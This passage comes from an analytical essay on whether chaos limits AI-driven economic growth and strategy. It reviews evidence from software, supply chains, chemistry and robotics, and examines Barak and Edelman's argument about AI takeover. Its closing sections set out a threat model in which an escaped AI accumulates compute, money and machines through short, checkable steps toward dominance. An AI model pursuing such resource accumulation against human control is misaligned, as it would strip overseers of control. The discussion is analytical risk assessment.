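A mistake about the rivals would matter much more. If they also began to double their industry every year, but two years after the leader, they would still have 2.4 times the leader's industry when they started and would keep that advantage. They would also have some warning, since the leader's share of world industry would rise to 18% after one year and 30% after two.

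Growth might also accelerate. Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, considers this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If AI lets countries turn output into more labour, which produces more output, then larger economies may grow at faster percentage rates than smaller ones. A simple equation for this is

x' = x²

Here x is the size of the economy and x' is how fast it grows. An economy that starts at size x0 reaches x0/(1 − x0·t) at time t, which goes to infinity as t approaches 1/x0. Any real economy would reach physical limits first.

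If the leader starts at 1.05 and the follower at 1, the leader's curve diverges at a time of about 0.95. Halfway to that time, the leader is only 10% ahead, and nine-tenths of the way there it is 50% ahead. At 99% of the way, the leader is at 105 and the follower at 17.5, a sixfold lead.

A small difference has grown into a large one, as it does in chaos, but here the curves never come back together, so the economy that starts ahead stays ahead. It is hard to know in advance which one that will be. If a fire at a chip plant could shift anyone's position by 5%, it might be easy to predict years in advance that someone would win but impossible to predict who. That would make victory hard for any one group to plan, but it would not protect everyone else from the winner.

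Economists disagree about whether the followers could keep up. *Automation and Growth Patterns in an Open Economy* (Momoda, Ogawa and Shimizu, 2024) presents a two-country model in which, if one country achieves perpetual growth by automating every task, the other cannot. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) presents a model in which growth accelerates but other economies stay a fixed time behind the frontier. As growth accelerates, the same delay leaves them with a smaller share of the leader's output. A country two years behind has 94% of the leader's output when both grow by 3% a year, but only a quarter when both double every year. The follower in the x' = x² race also stays a fixed time behind.

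### From a larger economy to domination

A huge economic lead does not by itself amount to domination. Binder argues that an automated economy could outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon, with no defence workers and ever fewer soldiers. In a Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. This is doubtful if the extra output comes from more copies of the same factories. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Canada's, which at 30 years per doubling would put Canada about a century behind, and it is not. The claim is more plausible if the leader uses its wealth and AI workers to do far more research, though even much better weapons might not decide a war.

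Forethought's essay also considers a peaceful route, in which one country outgrows all the others. If the other countries traded freely with each other, the leader would probably need to start with more than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise that share above half, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

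The objection that worries Forethought most is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, and their AIs might end up teaching German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. That would mean blocking sales its own companies wanted to make, so reaching dominance is a political problem as well as an engineering one.

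A single company would have a harder time. In Forethought's example, the company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to overtake the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. It could do this if its capital doubled every month, but with yearly doubling it would need nearly nine years. Forethought considers this route plausible but unlikely.

One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* was more confident that the leader could keep its secrets, because foreign spies would have no employees to recruit once AIs had replaced the human researchers. The commenter thought that even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and if other governments chose not to attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo.

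## How much sensitive dependence there is in software, factories, molecules and machines

Nearly every engineered product has something chaotic inside it, so the engineering argument's premise that what engineers build mostly avoids chaos is false if taken literally. The air in a jet engine is turbulent, and the atoms in a steel beam jostle unpredictably. But the engine still gives steady thrust and the beam still holds up the roof. The argument therefore depends on whether the chaos affects anything the engineer cares about, and on whether chaos or something else limits how fast engineers can work.

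### Software

Software appears to be the worst case for the premise. The blog post *Software is Uniquely Chaotic* argues that changing a single bit, one 0 or 1 in a computer's memory, can have arbitrarily large effects on what a program does afterwards. Some programs are this sensitive by design. A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint, and changing one letter of a long document flips about half the bits of its fingerprint.

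Yet anyone who runs the same hash function on the same document gets the same fingerprint, on any computer. This is because a file is a list of 0s and 1s, which a computer can copy with no error, whereas nobody can measure a pinball's position exactly. As the starting error shrinks to zero, the prediction horizon grows without limit. The circuits also remove small errors during the computation. If a chip uses one volt to represent a 1 and the voltage sags to 0.9, the next circuit still treats this as a 1 and passes on a full volt.

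The time a program takes is much less orderly. Modern processors guess which instruction will come next and keep recently used data in small, fast memories, so a slight difference early on can change how long later steps take. In *Chaos in computer performance*, Berry, Gracia Pérez and Temam ran 26 standard test programs on a simulated processor. They found strong signs of chaos in the speed of several, including the file compressor bzip2, while the speed of others varied in a regular pattern. For bzip2, a forecaster would lose about 0.9 bits of information about the speed with every billion instructions. A forecaster who started with 13 bits, enough to know the speed to within about 0.01%, would have none left after 15 billion instructions, which is an eighth of the run and takes five seconds on a chip that executes three billion instructions a second.

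In *Experimental evidence of chaotic dynamics in computer hardware* (2007), Mytkowicz, Bradley and Diwan found chaos in the performance of a real processor. In a longer article, *Computer systems are dynamical systems* (2009), they reported that the pattern changed completely when they altered the program slightly or moved it to a different Intel computer. The program can be very simple. *Model-free quantification of time-series predictability* (2014) gives a four-line example that repeatedly fills in half a table of numbers.

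All these measurements concern how fast a program runs, and Berry and colleagues warn that they don't imply any variation in the program's final result. The compressor, for example, produces the same file whether it takes 40 seconds or 41.

Timing can affect the result when several processors share data. Suppose two processors each have to add 1 to a shared count of 5. If the second reads the count before the first has written its answer, both write 6 and one addition is lost. Multiprocessor machines have elusive errors that freeze web browsers and crash programs, and R&D World compared these errors to the butterfly effect. Programmers can prevent the lost addition by making the second processor wait until the first has written its answer, which slows the program somewhat.

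### Results that a computer can check

Because software repeats exactly, an AI can try out ideas very quickly wherever a computer can check the answers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

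*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that by the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same proof file, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, with scripts that let anyone repeat it.

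People took longer to understand the proof than computers took to check it. On November 22, Rubinstein's guide for human readers was already 265 pages long and still relied on 13 hypotheses it did not prove. But the proof's correctness did not depend on anyone following the whole argument. Nor did anyone have to predict how Claude would find the proof, because a reliable checker can reject failed attempts even if the search is erratic.

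A month earlier, an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that any algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT must take exponential time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the machine-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and researchers posted simpler versions within days. Anthropic published its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

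Engineers can check some working software in a similar way. Lean's website describes how Amazon Web Services tests Cedar, its language for rules about who may use which data. Engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean and prove that the model has certain security properties. They then compare the model with the real program to find any differences in behavior.

But a proof covers only what someone has stated. The Lean community had to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, which was fairly easy because experts had already written the statement in Lean and vetted it. It would be far harder to write down everything that an email service with millions of users should do under every combination of faults.

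### Training an AI model

Training a neural network is much more sensitive to small changes than running an ordinary program. The network starts with random weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and an algorithm adjusts them after each batch of examples to reduce the network's average error. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The trained networks differed about as much as networks that had started from different random weights.

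Even so, the final loss hardly changes from run to run. One reason is that many different sets of weights produce the same behavior. If two neurons in a layer swap places along with their connections, every weight involved has moved but the network behaves as before. The loss is also an average over very many examples, so many of the differences between two networks cancel out. And training is a form of closed-loop control, since every step measures the remaining error and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

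The effect of more computing power is predictable too. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that if developers spend their computing power well, the loss L falls with the amount C roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

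But it is hard to predict any particular behaviour from the loss. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random choices in training. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. A harder test included pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", and scores on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

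A company can therefore plan its spending around the average, but it has to test each new model for the behaviour it wants. Those test results would matter a great deal to anyone putting an AI in charge of a million robots.

### The outages of November 2026

Large live systems are the strongest evidence against treating software as orderly. On November 13, 2026, after a failed attempt in October, a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, installed a router on the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) network. This time a flaw in a fibre-optic line kept the router from configuring itself properly, and the technician forced the installation through.

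According to FAA head Bryan Bedford, in the Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), the bad installation set off a flood of messages that spread across the network. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights, and the FAA stopped most flights in the country for over four hours. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes the installation as the preliminary cause. L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, blames an incompatibility between two types of router.

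A day earlier, Microsoft's email and office services had failed in 74 countries. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, traces the failure to a defect in an update made months before. According to Microsoft (2026), the failure came when maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from its Teams service had moved onto the email gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. The system could normally cope with all three at once, but the defect made servers freeze under the extra load. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports that 14% of capacity was lost and that more than 80% of the affected gateway servers then failed.

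An invented example shows how a modest loss can have such a large effect. Suppose 100 servers share 80 units of traffic equally, and each freezes if its load goes above 0.95 units. Taking 14 offline for maintenance raises the load on each of the others to 0.93, which is safe. Three more units of traffic raise it to 0.965, and servers start to freeze. Once ten have frozen, the remaining 76 would have to carry 1.09 units each, so they soon freeze too.

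In both outages a small fault had a very large effect, and nobody had predicted when it would happen. But the faults grew because the systems ran out of spare capacity, and engineers can restore that without predicting the next fault, by adding servers or limiting how many messages one router may send. L3Harris says it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. A sceptic can fairly reply that nobody could have foreseen the failure from those successes.

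Many commentators linked the outages to hurried patching. AI tools had been finding security holes faster than before, and companies were racing to close them. *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella as saying that the company had to deploy fixes "instantaneously" instead of testing them as carefully as it used to. Companies that used to save patches for weekend nights were also installing them midweek, when a failure affects more people.

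The evidence that haste caused these outages is thin. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence blamed patching for an outage at the National Security Agency on November 17, but the agency said the network had gone down during scheduled maintenance. Microsoft's defect was months old, and the FAA's trouble began with a router. The government and the companies found no sign that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack.

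Still, Nadella's dilemma would remain even if AI could write a perfect-looking patch in a second, because someone would have to choose between waiting for realistic tests and risking an outage. Testing therefore limits the speed of patching more than chaos does. An AI could speed up the tests by running many copies of the system at once, if the copies contained the same hidden faults as the original.

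### Factories and their suppliers

Factory engineers try to make each step run the same way every time, and they can measure each part and adjust the machine that made it. Supply chains are harder to keep steady because a manager's order takes weeks to arrive and other managers react to it in the meantime.

The beer distribution game, which teachers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed around 1960, shows how badly this can go. Four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each week, they fill incoming orders and place their own with the next player up the chain, but the beer takes several weeks to arrive. Holding a case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and owing a case to a customer costs a dollar.

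In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, John Sterman (1989) analysed games in which customers bought four cases of beer a week for four weeks and eight a week after that. Nothing else changed from outside, yet the brewery's orders rose to an average peak of 32 cases. Teams ran up costs of about $2,000, ten times what they would have been with a good ordering rule. Sterman found that players gave only about a third of the proper weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received, so they kept ordering more to fix a shortage that was about to end.

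A single shop is enough to reproduce the mistake. Suppose beer takes four weeks to arrive and the shop is suddenly eight cases short. Each week the manager orders enough to cover normal sales plus half of the current shortage, ignoring what is already on its way. The manager therefore orders four extra cases in the first week and in each of the next three, because nothing has arrived yet. By week 8 the shop has a surplus of ten cases. The manager then cuts back, again for too long, so the shop is 12 cases short by week 15, and the swings keep growing.

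These swings can't grow forever, because orders can't fall below zero. A limit like this can produce chaos when it folds growing swings back into a bounded range. *Deterministic chaos in the beer production-distribution model* (Mosekilde and Larsen, 1988) simulated the whole chain with ordinary-looking ordering rules. The chain settled down, cycled regularly or became chaotic, depending on how strongly the managers corrected their stock and how much they took outstanding orders into account. In a related experiment, players made investment decisions for a simulated economy, and Sterman fitted a rule to each player's choices. Most rules were stable, but about 40% produced cycles or chaos.

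A simple change removes the swings in the shop. Let P be the stock plus everything already on order, P* the target for that total, and d the weekly sales. The manager orders

O = d + a · (P* − P)

where a is a fraction between 0 and 1. Each week P rises by O and falls by d, so next week's total is P + a · (P* − P), and the gap is 1 − a times as big as before. With a set to one half, the manager orders four extra cases, then two, then one. When the beer starts to arrive in the fourth week, the shortage shrinks to four cases, then two, then one, and never turns into a surplus. The manager didn't need a forecast for this, only a better rule for using information the shop already had.

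Real supply chains are messier, because customers' demand keeps changing and suppliers sometimes ration their goods. More intelligence helps with this too. In *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to play one of the four roles. Its ordering was close to the best possible when its teammates followed a sensible rule. When its teammates behaved like Sterman's players, the AI did much better than the sensible rule would have done in the same role.

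An owner who controlled every stage of an automated industry could share each factory's stock levels with all the others. If the owner relied on outside suppliers, it would still have to cope with swings in their stocks, which might slow the industrial explosion but probably wouldn't stop it.

### Large projects

Building the first factories would be less repeatable than running them. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report on a database of more than 16,000 large projects. Only 8.5% met their targets for both cost and time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Nuclear power stations cost on average 120% more than planned, and Olympic Games 157% more.

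Chaos is unlikely to be the main reason planners underestimate costs. If costs were just hard to predict, experienced planners could allow for the usual amount of bad luck and would not underestimate so consistently. Flyvbjerg and Gardner blame wishful thinking and, in some cases, deliberate understatement to win approval. A planner can correct for much of this by checking what similar projects cost.

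Extreme overruns are harder to allow for. Computing projects cost 73% more than planned on average, but the 18% that went more than half over budget cost 447% more on average. Delays can also multiply without sensitive dependence. If a machine needs 50 parts and each has a 98% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all of them do is only 36%. If spares raise each part's chance to 99.9%, the overall chance rises to 95%.

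Solar farms went over budget by only 1% on average, and wind farms by 13%. Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute this to repetition, since a solar farm has thousands of identical panels and the crew soon learns how to install them. The factories in the industrial explosion would have the same advantage after the first few copies, though the first factory might still be very late.

### Molecules

Chemists design a molecule, make it, test it, and use the results to improve the next design, so the first one doesn't have to be right.

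The motion of a protein's atoms is chaotic. Two simulations of a protein in water that begin almost identically soon differ in where each atom is, long before the protein could fold. But most proteins still fold into the same shape each time, because that shape has low energy and many paths lead to it. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes an AI trained to predict the final shape without simulating the motion. In a blind test, its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about the width of an atom.

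Making a molecule is repeatable for a similar reason. A milligram of a typical drug contains about 10¹⁸ molecules. If each had an independent 90% chance of forming correctly, luck would typically change the yield by less than one part in a billion. Chemists sometimes fail to repeat each other's work, but usually for reasons other than chance, such as an impure ingredient or a missing instruction. Before the journal *Organic Syntheses* publishes a procedure, a second laboratory repeats it. Bergman and Danheiser (2016) report in *Reproducibility in Chemical Research* that the journal had recently rejected about 7.5% of submissions because the second laboratory could not match the results.

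Crystals can be much more sensitive. In 1998 the drug company Abbott found that ritonavir, its HIV medicine, had begun to form a new and much less soluble crystal in the factory. A trace of the new form was enough to start more of it growing, and Abbott had to withdraw the capsules and develop another version. Chemists also use this sensitivity to control crystallization, adding a few seeds of the crystal they want so that the rest of the batch takes the same form.

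Effects in living bodies are far less certain. A 2021 report by the trade group BIO and its partners, *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, gives the share of drugs that pass each stage of testing in people.

| Stage | Share that pass |
|---|---|
| Phase I, mainly safety | 52.0% |
| Phase II, first signs of benefit | 28.9% |
| Phase III, large trials | 57.8% |
| Regulator's review | 90.6% |

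Multiplying the four success rates gives 7.9%, so about 12 in 13 drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Harrison (2016), in *Phase II and phase III failures: 2013–2015*, found that 52% of the failures with a known cause were due to lack of benefit and 24% to safety problems.

This uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance. A drug that does nothing for 3,000 patients would very probably do nothing for another 3,000, so its failure was a stable fact that nobody knew beforehand. Better models of the body could reveal more such facts before a trial begins.

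Early evidence on AI drug discovery is mixed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase I, well above the usual rate. The Phase II figure, based on very few drugs, was about 40%, which Jayatunga and colleagues considered close to the industry's historical average. AI seemed to have become good at designing safe, drug-like molecules before it became good at choosing which biological process to target.

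Tests in the human body are also hard to speed up. A trial measuring five-year survival takes at least five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that predicts survival. Someone seeking a decisive advantage could avoid this delay by concentrating on batteries, alloys and computer chips, which laboratories can test in hours or months.

### Atomically precise manufacturing

Davidson and Hadshar cite the engineer Eric Drexler when they describe the nanotechnology stage of the industrial explosion. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* proposed machines that would position reactive molecules and build products with every atom in its intended place.

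Heat is the obvious objection, since it keeps everything at this scale shaking. An arm that behaves like a spring of stiffness k, at absolute temperature T, has a tip that typically strays from its resting place by

σ = √(kB · T / k)

where kB is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a σ of 0.02 nanometres. If a reaction goes wrong when the tip is more than 0.1 nanometres off in a given direction, this happens about once in a million attempts. With an arm a quarter as stiff, it happens about once in 70.

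Chaos is not the obstacle here, because the shaking, though random, does not grow. A disturbed arm springs back, unlike a pinball, and an error in placing one atom doesn't make the arm miss the next by five times as much.

The chemist Richard Smalley argued instead that such machines could not be built. He said there wasn't room for enough "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that atoms would stick to the fingers. In a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Drexler replied that the proposal didn't need fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machines) already assemble molecules precisely. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can make only a limited range of things.

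A 2006 review by the US National Research Council, *A Matter of Size*, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become. If Smalley was right, no amount of intelligence could make these machines work as Drexler described. If Drexler was right, a superintelligence might design them much sooner than people could, though it would still have to build the first tools with existing ones. The engineering argument doesn't depend on this dispute, because ordinary robots and factories could also multiply.

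### Robots and vehicles

A robot arm in a factory, where the surroundings are arranged for it, can return to the same point to within about a tenth of a millimetre, thousands of times a day. Robots elsewhere have to work in surroundings that haven't been arranged for them. A robot can't predict exactly how a dropped shirt will fall, and neither can a person, but it can look at where the shirt landed and pick it up.

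This makes the ability to notice mistakes valuable. If a household task has 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task only 82% of the time. If it notices every failure and can retry the step once with the same chance of success, it completes the task 99.8% of the time. Retrying doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone, such as when the robot breaks a cup.

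Robots are getting better at this kind of recovery. Physical Intelligence (2025), in *π\*0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience*, trained robots partly on their own attempts at jobs such as folding laundry and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. A robot that still fails several times a day can be useful in a laundry where a person supervises it, but it could not run a factory alone.

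Driverless cars provide better figures, because companies have run them for millions of miles among people who had no part in the test. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo and its partners, compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated rates for human drivers on similar roads. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The first figure is uncertain because serious crashes are rare, and the cars drove only in areas that Waymo had chosen. The cars had to predict people's movements at most a few seconds ahead before new sensor readings could correct the predictions.

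Traffic as a whole can be unstable. AI Impacts notes that its flow may become chaotic and that city planners try to prevent this. Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008), in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, asked 22 people to drive round a circular track at a steady speed. Small variations grew until some cars had to stop, although nothing was blocking the road. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with one computer-controlled car among about 20 human drivers. The car damped the stop-and-go waves and cut total fuel use by up to 40%. It did this by driving smoothly and leaving room for slowdowns ahead, without having to forecast what any of the other drivers would do.

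Large fleets have a different weakness, which is that one fault can stop every machine at once. If a million robots each fail about once in 1,000 hours, independently of one another, about 1,000 fail every hour. The number will usually be within about 60 of that, so the owner can plan how many repair crews to hire. A shared fault makes that estimate wrong because the failures are no longer independent.

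Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of these. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that staff were slow to answer. Some cars held up traffic while they waited at junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. It then changed the software for the whole fleet.

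## The argument that unpredictability limits what strategy can achieve

Even if robots and factories work as their designers intend, someone still has to decide what to do with them. In their 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman argued that superhuman intelligence would help much less with such decisions than with engineering. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The further ahead anyone looks, the less they can predict.
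2. Beyond some horizon, a simple rule predicts as well as a great intelligence does.
3. Taking over the world requires strategy that reaches beyond that horizon.
4. The AI's opponents would be people with AI tools of their own, which would match it at shorter-range work.
5. Therefore, an AI with long-term plans would have no decisive edge.

The first two premises come from subjects like weather forecasting, and Barak and Edelman think economic forecasts behave the same way. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to work on questions that fall between "clocklike" ones, which a rule of thumb can answer, and "cloud-like" ones, which nobody can answer.

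A superintelligence's forecasting advantage can shrink as it predicts further ahead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it correctly answers 95% of yes-or-no questions about next month, while a good analyst gets 80% right and a coin flip gets 50%. If each forecaster's lead over the coin halves for every six months further ahead, then on questions three years further out the superintelligence is right 50.7% of the time and the analyst 50.5%. The gap between them shrinks from 15 percentage points to about 0.2.

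The third premise depends on what counts as long-term. Barak and Edelman use the term for goals that need planning on a scale similar to taking over the world, where scale includes the number of people involved as well as the time. For example, raising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, while winning a chess game or designing a bridge is a short-term one.

The fourth premise is a reply to people who compare a takeover to a chess match between a person and a computer. In a real conflict, the people could use computers too. Barak and Edelman suggest that developers could extract useful parts from an AI with long-term goals and use them as tools. They add that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates can learn it.

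However, this premise assumes that both sides have roughly equal tools. If one government's AI engineers were years ahead of everyone else's, it might win with ordinary strategy. The argument is about an AI that escapes human control, and Barak and Edelman accept that people could use AI for war and repression. So even if they are right, their argument gives little reassurance about a group that has a much better AI than its rivals.

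Barak later joined OpenAI and still thought that people could compete with AI. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), he argued that humanity could survive a superintelligence whose goals conflicted with ours. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made related predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

### Two firms

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI.

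In the first company, an AI adviser can simulate a decision's effects and explain how the decision would improve something measurable. For example, the adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human chief executive decides and can see later whether the decision worked.

An AI chief executive could follow a strategy that nobody can explain briefly, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen because of how thousands of possible continuations turn out. The owners might have to trust it for years before seeing any benefit. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would work in an unpredictable world, or that a sensible board would agree to one. They conclude that an AI engineer may well dominate a human engineer, but an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage, if any.

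The human chief executive may be too slow, though. If the AI staff bring 200 decisions a day and each takes ten minutes to consider, the chief executive needs 33 hours a day. The chief executive could leave nearly all the decisions to the AI, but then the company would be much like its rival.

Chess gives some reason to expect that human partners will eventually add nothing to what AI can do alone. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of people and programs regularly beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since 2017, when the program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human partner would no longer help. Chess is far more orderly than business, so people might stay useful for longer in a company.

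OpenAI currently resembles the first company. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's AI could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a system. But their role in these decisions isn't much evidence that people are better at strategy, since a company may also keep them in charge for safety.

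### Swedish army tests

Barak and Edelman also offer evidence about human leaders from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, which used the cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. The table shows how many standard deviations the average man in each occupation scored above the mean for all men.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
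| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 0.4 |

A man who scores 1.2 standard deviations above the mean outscores about 88% of men, and one who scores 0.6 above it outscores about 73%. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. Companies could surely afford such people, since the heads of large firms earned three times as much as doctors.

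The table only weakly supports the claim that intelligence matters less over long horizons. The heads of large firms scored almost the same as lawyers and political scientists. They also scored higher than the heads of small firms, even though running a larger firm presumably requires longer plans involving more people. Doctors may score highest partly because medical schools select students by academic results, which isn't how voters choose mayors.

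Companies also choose leaders for other qualities, such as charm, energy and experience. If companies pick the best person in 1,000 according to four equally important and unrelated traits, one of which is intelligence, the people they pick will average only about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. The Swedish average of 0.85 is well below that. Equally strict selection would produce an average that low only if intelligence accounted for about 6% of the differences in people's suitability for the job. So the Swedish figures suggest that either intelligence is a modest part of what makes a good leader or companies are bad at choosing leaders.

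But this evidence compares people, who all think at roughly the same speed and can attend only one meeting at a time. A superintelligence might read every document in a company overnight and negotiate with a thousand suppliers at once. The army scores can't show how much those abilities would be worth, because none of the men had them.

### How much a small advantage is worth

AI Impacts, which has also argued that chaos limits some abilities, thinks that Barak and Edelman have noticed a real effect but misdescribed it. Barak and Edelman suggest that reaching the best possible performance takes less skill when the goal is long-term, because simple rules are all that anyone can use. AI Impacts replies that finding good rules and knowing how to use them can be very difficult. In its view, chaos lowers the marginal benefit of intelligence, meaning how much results improve with each extra bit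 of it.

Hurricane insurance is an example. Nobody can say whether a storm will hit Miami on a given day nine years from now, but an insurer still has to set a price. Setting it well takes a lot of skill with statistics, physics and building design. Beyond some level of skill, though, a better analyst would improve the price only slightly, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the storms themselves.

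AI Impacts adds that the length of a plan is a poor guide to how predictable its outcome is unless one also considers how chaotic the system is. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but the path of a pinball bouncing among three disks becomes unpredictable in about 12 bounces.

On this account, a superintelligence keeps some advantage even in chaotic domains, and a larger one wherever people do badly for reasons other than chaos. AI Impacts therefore thinks it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. The organization says the argument shows that the difference in skill is smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero.

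Whether a small advantage is enough depends on how often the AI can use it. Suppose a strategist makes the right choice 55% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. After 400 independent decisions of equal importance, the strategist has a better than 97% chance of having made more right choices than wrong ones. With the 50.7% accuracy from the earlier example, it would take nearly 20,000 decisions to reach the same probability.

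A large investor might make that many decisions, but a government decides whether to go to war only a few times in a generation. Losing one war can also prevent it from making the later decisions over which its luck was supposed to average out. An AI that wanted to exploit a small advantage would therefore do better to make many small gambles that it could survive losing.

### Whether the argument proves too much

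The objection that arguments from chaos prove too much has less force against the 2022 essay, which accepts that human planning works and claims only that intelligence far above the human level would add little. But this implies that people are already close to the point where more intelligence stops helping. That would be a surprising coincidence, since human brains evolved to deal with small groups and nearby dangers, not to run a country of 300 million people.

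One possible answer, from Barak and Edelman, is that human progress has not depended on individuals becoming more intelligent. They say Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more knowledge, and that societies can combine many minds through writing and the internet. But this suggests another way for AI to gain an advantage. Millions of copies that shared everything they learned might accumulate knowledge much faster than people do, even if each was no more intelligent than Newton.

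The comparison with the weather also fails for things that keep growing. Unlike the temperature, a stock of factories or scientific knowledge doesn't have to return to an average, so whoever is ahead today may still be ahead in ten years.

Barak answered that one can divide such a system into a trend, which a fairly simple rule can predict, and noise, which nobody can predict far ahead. That may be right about prediction, but two people who know the same trend may not benefit from it equally. Even if everyone knew that robot factories would multiply, the advantage would go to whoever could build them fastest.

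### Long goals and short steps

One reader of the essay objected that scientists and engineers often plan further ahead than politicians, who may look no further than the next election. The mathematician Richard Hamilton worked out an approach to the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anyone knew whether it would succeed. Grigori Perelman completed the proof about 20 years later. Good software engineers also have to think years ahead when structuring a large program.

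Barak and Edelman can reply that a project's length matters less than whether people can judge the work on its own merits. A bridge has to stand for a century, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Mathematicians could check Perelman's proof as soon as he had written it, even though the research had taken decades. A company's ten-year strategy is different because nobody can be confident it works until the company has tried it.

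This makes the argument more accurate but also gives the AI a way around the unpredictability, because it can pursue a long-term goal through short steps that are easy to check. Without foreseeing the next ten years, it could try to finish each month with more computing power, money and machines, and change its methods whenever they stopped working. These resources are useful for almost any later plan. If enough such steps could add up to dominance, the third premise would be false, so a sceptic would have to show that no route of this kind works.

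Such a plan still has weaknesses. An AI that looks only a month ahead may build its best factories in a country that later seizes them. Its rivals can also watch its resources grow and join forces against it, which the AI would not foresee from a monthly count of machines.

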